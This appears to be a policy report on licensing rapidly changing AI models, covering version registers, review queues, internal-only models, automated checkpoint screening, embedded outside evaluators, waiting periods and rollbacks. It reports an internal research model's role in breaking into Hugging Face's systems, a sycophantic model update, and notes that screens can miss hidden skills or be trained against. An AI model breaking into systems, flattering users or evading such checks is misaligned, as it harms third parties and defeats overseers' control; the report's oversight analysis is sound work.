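An attestation covers only what the chip measured, so the signed list has to include any adapters, the system prompt and the filters as well as the main weights. Proof that one server holds the approved model doesn't show that the public's requests go there, so outside audits remain useful even with perfect hardware.

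### Secrecy, cost and models anyone can download

Developers will object that a full lineage entry reveals their most valuable secrets, including their data and training methods. The register could publish only the hash, the parents and the license status, and keep the rest sealed. The developer would also publish a hash of the sealed part, so inspectors could tell if it had been changed. For reruns, Shavit proposes a computing cluster that has no outside connection and keeps no data afterward. The developer would still have to trust the cluster, and a theft of Model A's weights from an inspection site could do more harm than a false register entry.

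The computation needed for inspection depends mostly on how much training the inspectors repeat. If each of Model A's 12 refreshes takes 3×10^24 operations, rerunning 1% of the training in all 12 takes 3.6×10^23, or about an eighth of the computation for one refresh. Rerunning all 40 customer fine-tunes in full would take only 4×10^22. It therefore seems reasonable to check every customer fine-tune fully and the developer's refreshes by sampling, with extra fingerprints to catch small insertions.

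For models that anyone can download, a register depends on voluntary reporting. No general rule makes a hobbyist report a variant, and uploaders on Hugging Face can leave the parent's name blank. Investigators could search for unreported descendants. Stemma takes 38 seconds to check a suspect model, so screening the 1.86 million public models would take one processor a little over two years, or 100 processors about eight days, not counting the time to download and load them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the screening would flag more than 18,000 unrelated models. Because the weights are public, investigators could then run Zhu and colleagues' test on the flagged models and discard nearly all the false alarms.

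It would be easier to regulate the few companies that host models than everyone who makes one. Google proposed in 2023 that sharing sites put a badge on signed models. A regulator could go further and require sites to ask uploaders for the hashes of a model's parents and to test a sample of the answers. Commercial hosting companies could do the same for the adapters they serve. Neither measure would affect someone who downloads a model, fine-tunes it on a private computer and never publishes the result.

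## When new versions arrive faster than reviews finish

A regulator that can identify every version still needs time to review each one, and the developer keeps training in the meantime. During a 30-day review of one version of Model A, the developer finishes four more refreshes and the online-learning offshoot saves 120 checkpoints. Even if the review goes well, officials approve a model that its developer considers four versions old.

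### The review queue

The number of versions under review at any time depends on how fast they arrive and how long each review takes:

versions under review = arrivals per day × days per review

If six developers each submit a refresh every 7.5 days, together they submit 6 ÷ 7.5 = 0.8 versions a day. With 30-day reviews, the regulator has 0.8 × 30 = 24 versions under review at a time. If each developer also submitted four checkpoints a day from an offshoot, another 6 × 4 × 30 = 720 versions would be under review.

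The regulator needs enough staff to review all 24 refreshes at once. If it can handle only 20, it finishes about 0.67 a day and the backlog grows by about 0.13 a day. After 90 days, 12 refreshes are waiting, and a new one waits 18 days for its review to start.

A fully staffed regulator delays releases but doesn't make them less frequent. The public still gets a refresh every 7.5 days, but each one is 30 days old. If the fifth refresh fails its review, though, the developer has already trained four more on top of it, and has to show that these later versions are free of the fault or go back to the fourth refresh. It could avoid this risk by waiting for each verdict before training the next refresh, but then it would complete only three refreshes in 90 days instead of 12.

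Sorting changes into tiers probably helps more than hiring more reviewers. In the earlier example of falling refusal rates, only the sixth refresh required a new review. If one refresh in six needs a new review, the regulator has four versions under review instead of 24.

### Release and review times in 2026

Real release schedules come close to Model A's fast pace. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic took 84 days to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and Cursor can produce a new Composer checkpoint in about five hours.

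Official reviews take weeks, and outside evaluators often need months. The evaluators' projects in the table are studies, and no release depended on them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, did two of these studies at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two others at OpenAI.

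| Review or evaluation | Length | Refreshes of Model A in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls on Fable 5, from order to lifting | 18 days | 2 |
| EU Code of Practice, minimum for most kinds of test | 20 business days | 3 |
| Government access under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | 4 |
| Transluce's pilot | 6 weeks | 5 |
| METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 10 |
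| METR's review of Anthropic's July 15 models, from that date to publication | 113 days | 15 |
| Apollo Research's pilot | 4 months | 16 |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July 15 models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. By the time METR published this on November 5, Fable 5.1 had been on sale for two months. Some of the 113-day delay came before METR started work in August, so the figure overstates how long the review took.

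Models also improve more during a review than they used to. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's other study, which compared the current pace of progress on well-specified tasks with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's best guess was that the pace had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. If the pace has doubled, models now improve as much during a 30-day review as they did during a 60-day review in that earlier period.

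### Versions that never leave the company

A release license doesn't cover the versions that a developer uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why these can be riskier than the public product. Employees sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give these versions access to the company's code and let them start training runs. Because no customer depends on a stable version, staff can fine-tune a model every day, connect it to other models, or split it into variants that keep changing separately. Nothing forces the company to declare a new version at any point.

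An internal model can do harm before anyone considers releasing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

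Internal versions also help build the models that officials will later see. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for most, perhaps 80%, of the speed-up at Anthropic. If an unreviewed checkpoint of Model A writes training data for the next refresh, it could pass on a fault that nobody has tested for. In the owl experiment described earlier, filtering the data did not stop a teacher model from passing its preference to a student built on the same base model.

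It isn't clear how far European law covers these versions. Andrš argues that a model may fall under the AI Act even if its maker never releases it, and that companies can't assume otherwise. Kwon and Casper show that the Act's text can be read either way. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, while Article 3(11) counts a company's "own use" as putting a system into service. A model that writes the company's production code seems to be in use, and one that engineers are only testing seems exempt, but many internal models are used and tested at the same time.

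Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must send the AI Office a detailed report only when it puts a model on the market. For a model it uses only internally, officials mainly see the company's general safety framework.

California's SB 53 goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state confidential summaries every quarter. Kwon and Casper point out that the summaries don't include the underlying test results. The law also requires a review before a company uses a model "extensively internally", but doesn't define "extensively". If Model A's offshoot stayed inside the company, it would produce about 360 checkpoints between summaries.

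A license could instead apply from a model's first internal use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), outlines possible legislation that would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. That would cover the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, but it would also add many more versions to the review queue.

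### Screening every checkpoint

Only automated tests can keep up with every checkpoint. If the developer runs the 1,800-trial comparison described earlier on each of the offshoot's four daily checkpoints, the new versions must answer 7,200 prompts a day. That is a small load for a service with many users, and a small company could manage it too if the regulator supplied the tests.

False alarms can overwhelm the experts who have to follow them up. Six developers with offshoots like Model A's would save 720 checkpoints in 30 days. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the screen would flag 36 harmless checkpoints, more than the 24 refreshes already under review. Retesting flagged checkpoints on new prompts would cut the false alarms to about two.

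A more serious objection is that a screen, like the update certificates described earlier, can miss hidden or untested skills. A developer that sees the results four times a day may also end up training its model to pass the screen.

Secret prompts held by an outside tester would make that harder. They wouldn't reveal hidden skills, so a pass should only mean that a version isn't moved ahead of others in the queue for expert testing. Screening is also the best answer to the complaint that licenses delay security fixes. A developer that finds a hole in its filter could release the repaired filter as soon as it passes the automated tests, and officials could examine it afterward.

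### Reviews at fixed intervals

A fixed schedule avoids arguments over which changes matter, but it can leave a dangerous version in use until the next review catches it. If that version appears at a random point between reviews, the average delay is

half the interval + the length of the review

If a review starts every 90 days and takes 30 days, a change waits an average of 45 + 30 = 75 days for a finished review, and can wait up to 120. Model A is refreshed ten times in 75 days. Kwon and Casper warn that quarterly reports may describe only single moments in a system that keeps changing.

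More frequent reviews have a limited effect because each review takes 30 days. Monthly reviews would cut the average delay to 45 days, including an average wait of 15 days for the next review to start. Unannounced dates would at least prevent a developer from releasing its riskiest update just after an inspection.

The cost also falls unevenly, because a company that ships one update a year would pay for as many reviews as one that ships fifty. The regulator could let a developer skip a review if the model, its tools and its safeguards haven't changed since the last one, but a small company that updates often would still pay for every review.

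### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company can watch training as it happens instead of waiting for a finished version. Two large developers tried this in 2026, under terms that differ in ways that matter for a license.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

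METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers where they relied on redacted evidence, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

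OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Its staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. But Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. It will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

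Access to employees is limited too. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

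One part of OpenAI's program is well suited to models that keep changing. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and it can test checkpoints saved during the run, which a release review would never cover.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has close social ties to the company, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. In its November reports, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and disclosed the redactions, which slightly weakens the objection about social ties. The objection about staffing still holds. METR's study occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and addressed mainly one question, and no team of that size could follow 120 checkpoints a month.

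A license could give evaluators the authority they lack by making their access a condition of approval, so a company that threw them out would lose its license. Evaluators would also need to report directly to the regulator, without company redactions. Amodei proposes mandatory access at all frontier companies. Hosting six evaluators is a small burden for Anthropic, but they would equal a tenth of the workforce at a start-up of 60. Regulators could spare smaller firms by applying the rule only above a spending threshold, but then it wouldn't cover dangerous models from those firms.

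### A wait between generations

A rule could also make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's version of this rule. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones, and an agency could extend that period.

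Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

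Critics reply that the wait would slow progress only a little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in a forecasting model made by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous version, which is only slightly worse. If each refresh of Model A had to wait 60 days, eight would be waiting at any time, but the staff would still get a better model every 7.5 days.

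Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, got similar results. In his forecast, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement adds little confidence. They also assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, while Amodei's wording covers only significantly better models. Lifland still supports the idea but wants a longer wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

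For a license, whether the wait gives testers enough time matters more than how much it delays superintelligence. A 60-day wait is long enough for a 30-day review, the EU code's 20 business days, or Transluce's six-week pilot, but a 14-day wait is too short for any of them.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file each checkpoint's hash with an auditor to identify the exact version, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set period, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90. The rule would apply when any checkpoint in a model family is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer could not avoid the wait by splitting one large gain into many small ones. The developer could keep training during the wait, because a ban on training would encourage it to submit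 fewer checkpoints for testing.

Amodei's waiting period restricts only research, so a company could still send customers a security fix immediately. annawang's waiting period would also stop the company's own security team from using a repaired model during an attack, so the proposal lets the auditor release one named checkpoint early for a specific incident. A public body would later confirm or revoke the exception.

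The burden on smaller companies depends on what else they can use during a review. A large developer can work with last quarter's model, but a company whose first strong model is under review would have to do without AI help or buy it from a competitor. annawang would exempt models below a minimum level of capability, which would spare most small firms but not a new firm that reaches the frontier.

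### Returning to an earlier version

If a dangerous version is released, the regulator could order the company to go back to the last approved one. This can be quick for a model that runs on the company's servers. OpenAI needed about a day to finish withdrawing the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Going back is also less disruptive than a shutdown like the one in June, which left customers without Fable 5 for nineteen days.

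However, an earlier version may be less safe in other ways. Suppose Model A's seventh refresh is too good at hacking but resists a jailbreak that works on the sixth. Returning to the sixth would let attackers use that jailbreak again. The developer could restore the old weights and keep the newest filter in front of them, but it would have to test that combination before an emergency and keep an approved version ready to run.

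Rolling back an online-learning model can mean losing a month of learning. If investigators trace a fault to a checkpoint from 30 days ago, all 120 later checkpoints may have inherited it. Each checkpoint takes up a terabyte, so the developer can easily store them all and search for the last good one. The rollback order would not cover other models that had learned from the faulty version's answers, and the regulator would need the lineage register to find those.

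Withdrawing a new version can harm customers. A small firm that has rebuilt its product around that version could find the product broken overnight and have no engineers free to fix it. A few days' notice would help, but waiting is unsafe when the danger is immediate.

Companies may also fear that officials will use such orders arbitrarily. Amodei accepts that the government should be able to block releases and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, but only through "a well-defined administrative process". Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather give the government this power than leave the decision to companies. A rollback order could be easier to justify than a ban, because it can be based on a limit written into the license and leaves a working product in service.

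### If capability jumps within weeks

Suppose the license allows Model A to solve up to 20% of the hacking tasks, and its score rises from 13% to 45% in two refreshes, or 15 days. Under a fixed 90-day schedule, the response would come, on average, ten refreshes too late.

Automated screening would catch the jump on the day the developer tested the new refresh, if the test included the right tasks. The license would then have to bar both public and internal use of that refresh until experts had examined it. A fixed 14-day wait could run out halfway through the review, so it would be safer for the wait to end when the review does. But officials could then hold up a company by working slowly, so they would need a deadline and a duty to explain any extension.

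Embedded evaluators might notice the jump even earlier, from mid-training checkpoints. Under the 2026 arrangements they could warn the company, and in Transluce's case the board's safety committee, but they had no power to stop anyone from using the model. They would be useful against a sudden jump if they could call the regulator the same day and the regulator could impose a temporary hold.

The wait between generations would limit how far the jump could feed into the next model, but only if the wait started automatically when the score passed 20%. If the developer first had to decide whether the gain was "significant", arguing over that could easily take longer than the two refreshes that produced the gain.

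If the jump is in a skill that nobody tests, the screen misses it and the automatic hold never starts. The regulator then depends on evaluators or users noticing something odd, and on an order to go back to an earlier version. That order can work within a day for a hosted model, but it can't undo an attack that has already happened or recall weights that people have downloaded.
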